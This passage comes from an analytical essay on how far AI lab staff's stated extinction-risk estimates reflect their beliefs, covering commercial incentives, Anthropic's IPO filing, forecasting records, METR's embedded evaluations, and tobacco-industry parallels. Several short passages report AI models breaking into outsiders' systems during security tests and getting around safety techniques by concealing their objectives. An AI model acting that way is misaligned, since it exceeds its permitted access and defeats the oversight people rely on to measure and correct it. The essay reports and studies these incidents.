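These statements show that some senior people at the labs hold high risk estimates and will state them publicly under their own names. Hubinger and Nanda gave only lower limits, so either might privately put the risk at 12% or 50%. Marks's "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. The computer scientist Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, also complained that Marks's wording is vague, asking which outcomes are as bad as extinction.

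These insiders differ less from other AI researchers than the news coverage suggested. Nolan notes that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure covers only ten years, while the survey question had no deadline, so comparing them directly understates how high his estimate is.

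None of this evidence shows the average risk estimate among lab staff. Even 1,300 signatories would be about 5% of the roughly 26,000 people LinkedIn listed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July, and some of the signatories worked elsewhere. If the signatories' average estimate is 20%, the same list of names could come from labs with an overall average of about 3%, where everybody else puts the risk at 2%, or from labs with an average of 20%, where everybody else agrees with the signatories but didn't sign.

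Staff with high estimates of AI risk are also more likely to speak publicly than staff with low ones, because an employee who thinks AI will probably kill everyone has an urgent reason to say so, while one who thinks it probably won't has little reason to post anything. Palisade added a further selection effect by looking for people with concerns to share, and Mills added one by reporting on a dispute over safety.

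Gao's case shows why the views of outspoken staff can't be taken as representative of their colleagues'. In one of the starkest comments beside the July statement, Gao wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". But Gao had also guessed that the vast majority of people at OpenAI don't take extinction seriously. Coxon's account of what staff believe varies. He wrote that "the people building AI" believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but also that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

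Coxon told the BBC that some colleagues were thinking about buying rural property because they expected instability, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). If they do, they will be acting on their fears, which the mortgage managers before the 2008 crash did not do. But a house in the country protects its owner against riots or power cuts, not extinction. Coxon also didn't say how many colleagues were considering it.

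### People who dispute the picture

Some critics think the warnings are marketing, which would mean that public statements exaggerate what staff believe. Others think the fear is sincere but not well founded. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks Coxon was in a position to describe views that are common, though "presumably not universal", at OpenAI and Anthropic. Marcus calls Hubinger's reply corroborating evidence, and is alarmed that people keep building something they consider so dangerous. But he doubts that these people know much about how the world works outside their technical field, and says he has never seen a convincing account of how a superintelligent machine would kill every human.

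Critics also questioned Coxon's standing. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a post by the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that anyone could reach such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Six weeks appears to be wrong, since Coxon told Axios he had spent four months at Anthropic, and he had worked at OpenAI for more than two years before that. His time at Anthropic was still short, which is a fair reason to give his account of its culture less weight than Hubinger's or Marks's.

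Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air conditioning technician about climate change, The News International reports. The comparison is a reason to doubt Coxon's forecast, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone an expert on what it will do to the world. It is a weaker objection to his account of his colleagues, because people generally know what their coworkers talk about.

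## Do commercial interests raise or lower stated risk?

Companies make public statements about AI risk too, and they have investors, customers and regulators to think about. Some critics say these interests lead companies to exaggerate the danger, and others say to play it down. Either claim could be true however dangerous AI is, because both are about the difference between what people at a lab believe and what they say.

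### The claim that companies exaggerate

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects several versions of the claim that warnings about AI risk serve companies' commercial interests. One is that the warnings work as advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to run a business. Another is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. The most popular is regulatory capture, the idea that if the government decides only a few well-connected companies can be trusted with AI, it may shut out everyone else.

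In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. A month later Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people were using dubious studies to get freely available models regulated out of existence. In September 2026 Sacks said nobody should pretend that the companies' motives for slowing down were altruistic, according to the Korean news report *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (Jeong, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the warnings "fearmongering". John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity firm, told TechRadar he had been inclined to think the calls for a slowdown "purely performative". The British politician Darren Jones noted the charge of "marketing hype" without endorsing it and wrote that governments had to step in either way, according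 to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Alexander replies that researchers with no company to promote are just as worried. Over half of the 1,580 people who answered AI Impacts' 2024 survey, most of them academics, put at least a 10% chance on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Companies therefore probably did not invent the danger, but they could still exaggerate it. For example, executives who privately put the risk at 5% could talk as if it were 50%.

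Alexander also points out that some executives were worried before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei debated the risk from superintelligence with others concerned about AI safety in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested a coalition of labs to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. This history is strong evidence that Amodei didn't make up the fear to sell shares in 2026, but weaker evidence about how loudly Anthropic would voice that fear if doing so drove customers away.

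### The claim that companies play it down

Alexander calls the supposed plot to exaggerate the danger "incredibly dumb", and people who suspect companies of hiding the danger might agree. Warnings can frighten customers and investors, and they invite lawsuits, regulation and demands to stop.

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, says technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, is OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, argue that investors have bet on speed and won't let the companies slow down. They cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven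 months to August 2026.

Nvidia, which sells the chips that labs train their models on, is the clearest case of a company playing down the danger. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advising in September, "Run as fast as you can." That week President Trump phoned Huang while Huang was on stage and called the fears about AI a hoax. Huang told Trump he was right, according to Huxiu's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the dispute.

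Labs can also weaken their safety promises while continuing to warn about AI risk. According to Huxiu's commentary, OpenAI had dropped the word "safely" from its official mission by the end of 2025, and Anthropic had removed its conditions for pausing the training of stronger models.

### Companies with different things to sell

If commercial interests shape what companies say, companies with different businesses should say different things. The leaders' responses in September 2026 partly fit this pattern.

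| Company | Its business | How a slowdown might affect it | Its leader's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading AI models | Lower training costs, slower growth | Called for slower development |
| OpenAI | Leading AI models | The same | Agreed |
| SpaceXAI | Models that trail the leaders | Time to catch up | "Dario is right" |
| Google DeepMind | Models, within a much larger company | Unclear | Agreed with the direction |
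| Nvidia | Chips | Lower sales | Opposed |

Nvidia has the most obvious reason to oppose a slowdown, and Huang is the only one of the five executives who opposed one. But it is too easy to find a selfish motive for the others. Huxiu's commentary suggests that Amodei wanted to raise Anthropic's share price before its listing, that Sam Altman wanted an excuse to delay OpenAI's listing, and that Elon Musk wanted his rivals to wait for him. If a slowdown helps a company whether it is ahead or behind, and whether it is selling shares or delaying the sale, then nothing these executives said could have counted against the theory that they were acting out of self-interest.

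The same pattern could arise because people choose companies that fit views they already hold. Amodei feared superintelligence years before founding a company known for its caution, and someone who thought that fear was unfounded would probably be more comfortable running a chip company.

A more precise prediction, based on regulatory capture, is that labs will support rules that burden small rivals more than themselves. The evidence is mixed. California's SB 53 imposes its heaviest duties only on large developers, so most start-ups avoid them. OpenAI's opposition to mandatory audits would be odd if the company wanted regulators to shut out competitors. Anthropic's proposals to Congress would keep state AI laws in force unless federal law were at least as strict, and would preserve people's right to sue under state law. However, Jeong notes that start-ups with little money and few staff may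 struggle to meet standards that the large labs helped set.

### Before and after a sale of shares

A company that expects warnings to raise its share price will probably warn more before selling shares, while one that expects them to lower it will probably keep quiet until the sale is over. Anthropic's year allows a rough test of this.

| 2026 | Share sales | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| January | | Amodei calls substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" |
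| May and June | Anthropic raises $65 billion and submits a draft filing for a listing | Amodei urges governments to move faster on AI |
| September | Preparations for the listing continue | Amodei calls for slower development |
| October | Anthropic publishes its filing | The filing warns of risks to humanity |
| November | The shares begin trading on the 19th | On the 30th, Anthropic delays training its next model |

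Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gives the size of the May funding round, and Anthropic (2026) announced the draft filing on 1 June. The January statement comes from Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which also warned against "doomerism". Quartz thought the essay read partly as "a positioning statement". Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared political institutions to Tolkien's slow-speaking Treebeard.

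Amodei therefore became more willing to slow down as the listing approached, as the exaggeration claim predicts. But in the same months OpenAI's models had hacked another company, and Coxon had resigned from Anthropic four days before the September essay. OpenAI's leaders were also warning of danger, with no listing close at hand. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The timing fits a sincere reaction to events as well as it fits a sales pitch. It fits less well with the idea that Anthropic hides the danger from investors, since Amodei could have waited ten weeks to publish.

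OpenAI's listing is a better example for critics. The company said it was waiting until 2027 to list for safety reasons, but Jeong points to a New York Times report from June, before the calls for a slowdown, that OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

On 30 November investors could react to an actual delay, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) adds that it paused the general release of new advanced models.

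Investors evidently didn't expect the delay to do Anthropic much harm. They may have liked the caution, or been relieved that the delay was so short. There had also been rumours over the weekend, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed, that it had used AI to make a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Some investors may have bought the shares because they thought Anthropic had a more powerful model than was publicly known.

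### What Anthropic told investors

Reuters reported in September that Anthropic planned to warn investors about existential risk, and the company's SEC filing became public on 26 October. In it, Anthropic states that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could, without appropriate safeguards, "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026).

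American securities law encourages broad warnings like this. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a new listing can sue if the company's registration statement misstated or left out an important fact. They can claim any loss below the offer price without proving that the company meant to mislead them. Anthropic's offering raised at least $81 billion, so if the price fell 10% below the offer because of a risk it hadn't disclosed, the claims could reach about $8 billion. Courts are also more likely to dismiss complaints about an optimistic forecast if the company gave specific warnings alongside it. An extra warning does the company little harm by comparison, especially when the public has already heard it.

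Anthropic's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to mention extinction whether its executives put the risk at 1% or 20%. Omitting it would have been especially unwise after Hubinger's public estimate.

The length of the warnings is also a poor guide to how worried the company is. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, used 50,400 words, even though hardly anyone expects quantum computers to cause human extinction.

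The law doesn't fully explain how much companies say about risk, since companies subject to the same rules make different choices. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages on risks, while its rival SpaceX spent 38 of more than 250. The State of AI, a small news site, argues that Anthropic's earlier talk of extinction risked little and was good for its brand, whereas a prospectus makes the company legally responsible for what it says. That is true, but a company has much more legal reason to fear understating a risk than overstating one. The warning suggests that Anthropic couldn't safely dismiss the danger, but it doesn't show how likely its executives think the danger is.

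Anthropic's disclosures about past events are more informative. The company reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during security tests. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might therefore become less able to measure their alignment.

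*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, while the sentence written for investors gives no number. The company may be softening its message for potential shareholders, but lawyers would probably have removed any such number because nobody could defend its accuracy in court. The founders' letter in the same filing presents Anthropic as a company created largely to help the world avoid AI's dangers, so the warnings to investors appear alongside a reason to invest.

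### Slowing down together

Amodei's September essay proposed outside evaluators inside every lab, shared safety standards and international coordination. Altman agreed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to the first step. The Jerusalem Post noted that both companies launched new models that month, although OpenAI held back a more powerful one. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, summed up their version of pacing as "don't speed up a lot".

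In November Amodei proposed that labs wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

Sincere and cynical executives might both ask the whole industry to do more than they will do alone, because slowing down together costs each lab much less than slowing down alone. Suppose two labs each earn $20 billion a year and spend $12 billion of it training better models. If only one lab stops training, it loses $15 billion of its revenue to the other. The table shows one lab's yearly profit.

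| | The other lab keeps training | The other lab stops |
|---|---|---|
| This lab keeps training | $8 billion | $23 billion |
| This lab stops | $5 billion | $20 billion |

Each lab earns more by training, whatever the other does. But if both stop, each earns $20 billion, compared with $8 billion if both train. They would therefore have a reason to want an agreement to stop even if they thought AI was perfectly safe. Jeong makes the same point about real labs, which could save on training and keep selling the models they have already released.

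Real labs might save less than this. Mills notes that some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments, so it could end up paying for capacity it no longer needed. Investors who bought shares expecting rapid growth might also sell them.

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely by endorsing Amodei's essay on the day it came out, and that subscriptions will be worth less as a result (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down alone. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they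 also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control safety, so the plaintiffs don't treat the danger as marketing.

Sacks had argued that companies could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they think it is too dangerous. The lawsuit shows why they might hesitate. Amodei's essay had already asked the government to mediate such talks, or at least enable them. Any executive who calls for a joint slowdown now also takes a legal risk. That risk makes the next such call slightly more credible than the first.

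### Statements against interest

American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but make an exception for some statements that damaged the speaker's interests, because people rarely say such things unless they believe them. The same reasoning applies to warnings about AI.

Suppose half of all AI executives privately think the risk is high, and the other half don't.

| | Worried executives who warn | Unworried executives who warn | Chance that an executive who warns is worried |
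|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings cost the company money | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Warnings make the company money | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Executives give fewer warnings about AI when warnings cost money, but each one is then better evidence of what the speaker believes. If warnings make money, hearing one raises the probability that the speaker is worried from 50% to only 60%. These percentages don't measure whether the worry is justified, since a sincere executive can still be wrong about AI.

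In practice it is hard to tell which row applies, because the same warning can help a company with one audience and hurt it with another. Coxon said he joined Anthropic for its safety reputation, so talking about danger can attract talented staff. But the September essay risked angering a government that Anthropic had reason to appease, since the Trump administration opposes a slowdown and Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. The effect also depends on what the speaker proposes. In the example of the two labs, a company could make money by asking everyone to stop but would lose money if it stopped alone.

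Moving staff to safety work is therefore better evidence of concern than publishing an essay. Anthropic was moving about 100 people in November, or about 2% of its workforce, and they can't build the next model while they work on safety. Its proposal to leave people free to sue under state law also looks contrary to its interests, though less so because its rivals would face the same lawsuits. A warning from Huang would be stronger evidence than one from Amodei, because Nvidia has no reputation for caution to protect and would sell fewer chips if people acted on the warning.

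Amodei's November essay also contains reassurance. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes him as writing that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", and that he believes AI can be built safely. He may sincerely think so, but Anthropic could hardly stay in business if its chief executive thought the opposite, so these claims deserve more suspicion than his decision to delay a model.

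## Access to unreleased models and the forecasting record

If privileged access is the main reason for the gap, insiders should have a better forecasting record than outsiders, and outsiders should move towards the insiders' view once a lab shows them the same data. By late 2026 there was some evidence on both points.

### What staff see before the public does

Staff use new models before customers do, including some that are never released. The charts in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* show internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from its release. Staff also see training go wrong, whereas outsiders mostly see the runs that end in a product. In one case, a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs, and an engineer used Claude to find the cause in about two hours.

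Staff may know things months before the public does. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The company's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a warning threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the report as less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Outsiders learned of this wording in November, when METR published its review.

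A lab can also hold evidence of an incident without anyone there understanding it. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026, but Rosenbacke and colleagues report that the engineers grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which led Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three break-ins by its models and later a fourth. Working at Anthropic before that search would have done little to help someone learn of them.

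Access also varies within a lab. METR's analysis uses the date when most of Anthropic's employees could use a model, which suggests that some had it earlier. A recruiter may never see the training data that a researcher checks daily. Even people with good access disagree about what they see. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the company's acceleration was due to AI.

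The delay could grow. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. They thought labs would want to deny competitors the models and save scarce computing power for their own research. The main argument for public release was that labs need revenue to satisfy investors.

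### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to 18 months.

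The table shows some of the questions. The median expert's programming forecast comes from a late-2025 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September |
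| Score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 14% (median expert), 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025, by Todd's count |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July |
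| When AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

This ranking is consistent with access making people more accurate, since the leaders of AI companies know the most about their own models. But these leaders have other reasons to predict fast progress, such as attracting investors, and anyone who routinely predicts fast progress will look accurate in a period when it happens. Company leaders also partly control the outcome when the question is about revenue or release dates.

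Someone without current access to unreleased models could forecast about as well as people who had it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd looked at. Events moved 70–90% as fast as it described. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the year before, so he may have benefited from what he learned there, but he could no longer see its unreleased models.

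Seeing the next model early helps a forecaster less than knowing the correct trend. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. Over 18 months, the slower trend multiplies task length by 6 and the faster one by 23. Someone who sees a model three months early is ahead by a factor of only 1.7, even on the faster trend. Early access is more useful for telling which trend is right than for the head start. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow mainly because nobody outside the labs could be sure in early 2025 that the recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the two trends.

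Todd's comparison has several limits. He chose the questions, and several of the forecasts are his own. The leaders made public remarks instead of answering the panels' questions, so nobody can give them a comparable score. Most of the outcomes also depend on how fast models improved, so six misses in the same direction are closer to one big miss than to six independent ones. The comparison covers company leaders but not ordinary lab staff.

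Outsiders' forecasts over shorter periods were better. The research group Epoch AI examined another set of predictions for the end of 2025. The median forecast for the top FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low by 13 points on a test of simple computer use and by 20 points on a cybersecurity test.

The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record, from a tournament it held in 2022. In September 2025, it reported that superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across these tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. The experts were less surprised, which fits Todd's ranking. But the tournament compared people who know the subject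 with people who are good at forecasting, so it can't show what access to a lab adds.

### Accuracy about capability and accuracy about catastrophe

Suppose an outsider sees a 30% chance of very powerful AI within ten years and a 20% chance of disaster if it arrives, for a risk estimate of 6%. An insider puts these chances at 60% and 50%, for an estimate of 30%. AI then advances as fast as the insider predicted.

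The outsider now has a good reason to adopt the insider's 60%, which would raise the outsider's risk estimate to 12%. Raising it to 30% would mean adopting the insider's 50% as well, and the forecasting record is not evidence for that number. The same applies to a calm insider who puts the two probabilities at 60% and 2%, for a risk estimate of about 1%. Being right about speed gives us no extra reason to trust their 2%.

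Most forecasters badly underestimated what AI models would be able to do by now, but they correctly expected that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. Some forecasts about safety can also be scored, such as whether a model will escape a test environment or whether a lab will notice. OpenAI's slowness to understand its own network traffic suggests that insiders aren't always good at predicting whether a lab will notice, but it is a single case.

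### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Staff testimony matters most when a lab's tests can no longer measure its models. The clearest example is the Opus 4.6 survey, whose key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it.

After following up with the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely", Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. This was slightly inaccurate because one of the five never answered the question directly. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a negative one, and wrote that an accurate summary would be that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer. Anthropic said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become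 more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who thought it was 1%, so even a unanimous result would have shown little. METR recommended adding a "very unlikely" option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how long each person had used the model, because people can't easily judge the limits of a system they have barely tried.

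Other staff surveys asked how much faster AI makes people work.

| Survey | Who answered | Self-reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic system card, the safety document published with a model | Heavy users | Median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| March 2026 poll about Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | Median about 4 times as much output as without AI |
| October 2026 polls about the best internal model | Staff voting by emoji in the company's chat | Average about 12 times as fast |

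The system card's figures come from a LessWrong post by wunan, which quotes a reader who thought they were inflated because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Anthropic expected that the true gain in March was somewhat below four. The likely error in these surveys is therefore to exaggerate what AI can do, whereas the wording of the Opus 4.6 survey encouraged staff to understate it, and the same employees could make both errors.

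The October figure seems hard to square with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the two are compatible. Better models come from more computing power as well as better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast for the models to improve twice as fast overall. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time, and if the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then:

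speed-up in methods = √(speed-up in researchers' work)

For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers therefore have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. That is close to what staff reported, but the agreement may be luck, because the calculation is very rough and METR treated the emoji votes as very loose evidence.

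### Evaluators with access but no shares

Outside evaluators can see some of what staff see without owning shares in the company. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised them permanent access to Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). Anthropic announced its first partner a week later. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access like an employee's, letting them watch models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. There are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report it.

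An evaluator can have a financial stake in an AI lab without owning shares in it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture, a consulting firm, for its evaluation work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

METR is more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access, and set out the principle that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. Six METR employees have desks, company computers, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that METR takes no payment for the work and no donations from AI companies or their staff. Some of its money comes from government bodies such as the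 UK's AI Security Institute. METR still depends on labs for continued access, and its employees aren't a random sample of outsiders, because they chose careers measuring AI's dangers.

Evaluators' access can also be limited. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But when METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic from August to October, it worked from records and about fifteen interviews, and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

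### What METR concluded after looking inside

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of how access affects outsiders' views. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

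The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. It rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other developers' models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend.

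Mowshowitz also reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Public data similarly surprised Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people about 24 hours. By March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) called the forecast much too conservative.

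METR's staff therefore moved towards the view that Anthropic's leaders had been expressing in public, though they held no shares in the company. This supports the idea that some of the gap in expectations about speed comes from differences in information. Social influence could also explain the shift, because the team spent eleven weeks among Anthropic's employees, and the hired advisers in Moore and colleagues' experiments leaned towards their clients even when they weren't paid to. But METR found the acceleration greater than Anthropic had admitted in August, so it did more than repeat its hosts' public statements.

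Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the result and thinks others shouldn't have been. People at the labs had been saying for months that what they saw inside was alarming, so outsiders could have adjusted their expectations in advance, as Bayes' rule requires. After reading only the public version, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had crossed its warning threshold.

Most outsiders still can't check the result. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers who accept METR's conclusion are trusting a second group of insiders, though one with less money at stake.

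### The same models, judged from inside and outside

| Models | The lab's judgment | The outside judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research | The same, but the lab's evidence was inadequate (METR) |
| Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Low risk, with research sped up by less than a factor of 2 | Low risk, but they had plausibly crossed the warning threshold (METR) |
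| Anthropic's models in autumn 2026 | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold | It had already met it (Cotra, in a personal capacity) |

The second row comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). In all three cases the outsiders were slightly more worried than the lab, but they disagreed about the strength of the evidence or how near a threshold was, not about whether existing models were likely to cause a catastrophe. On the pace of research in August, METR was closer to Anthropic's private wording than its public wording. It calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from a figure in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between lab and evaluator may therefore reflect what Anthropic was willing to say more than what its staff believed.

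These reviews cover the danger from particular models, so they can't show whether evaluators and staff would give different estimates of the chance of extinction.

The published reviews could also be a biased sample if labs can suppress the harsh ones. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, though METR could say publicly that it was working on one, so a veto would probably have attracted attention. Anthropic had the same right over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of a different section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. Under the October arrangement Anthropic can no longer veto publication, but it can still require evaluators to remove certain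 kinds of information.

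## Tobacco, oil, nuclear power and virology

Nobody can yet check what people at AI labs privately believe about extinction against what happens. Some older industries are easier to check, because lawsuits, journalists and accident inquiries have exposed their internal records, or because enough years have passed to test their forecasts.

### Tobacco

In 1963 Addison Yeaman, general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Federal prosecutors investigated them for perjury but brought no charges. The memo proves that someone senior at Brown & Williamson knew nicotine was addictive thirty years earlier, but it doesn't establish what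 any of the seven believed when they testified.

Passive smoking left more room for honest doubt, because the danger to any one person is much smaller. Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, compared the lung cancer risk from other people's smoke to that of smoking a fifth of a cigarette a day. By then, expert committees in several countries had concluded that the hazard was real. According to *“Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda” in China*, British American Tobacco still planned in 2000 to use the website of a Beijing liver foundation to deny any direct correlation between passive smoking and lung cancer.

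*Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined how far tobacco industry ties predicted the conclusions of 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Two assessors judged the articles' quality without knowing who had written them. Thirty-nine articles concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of those. Barnes and Bero adjusted for each article's quality, peer review, topic and year, and found that the odds of this conclusion were 88 times as high when authors had industry ties (95% confidence interval 16 to 477).

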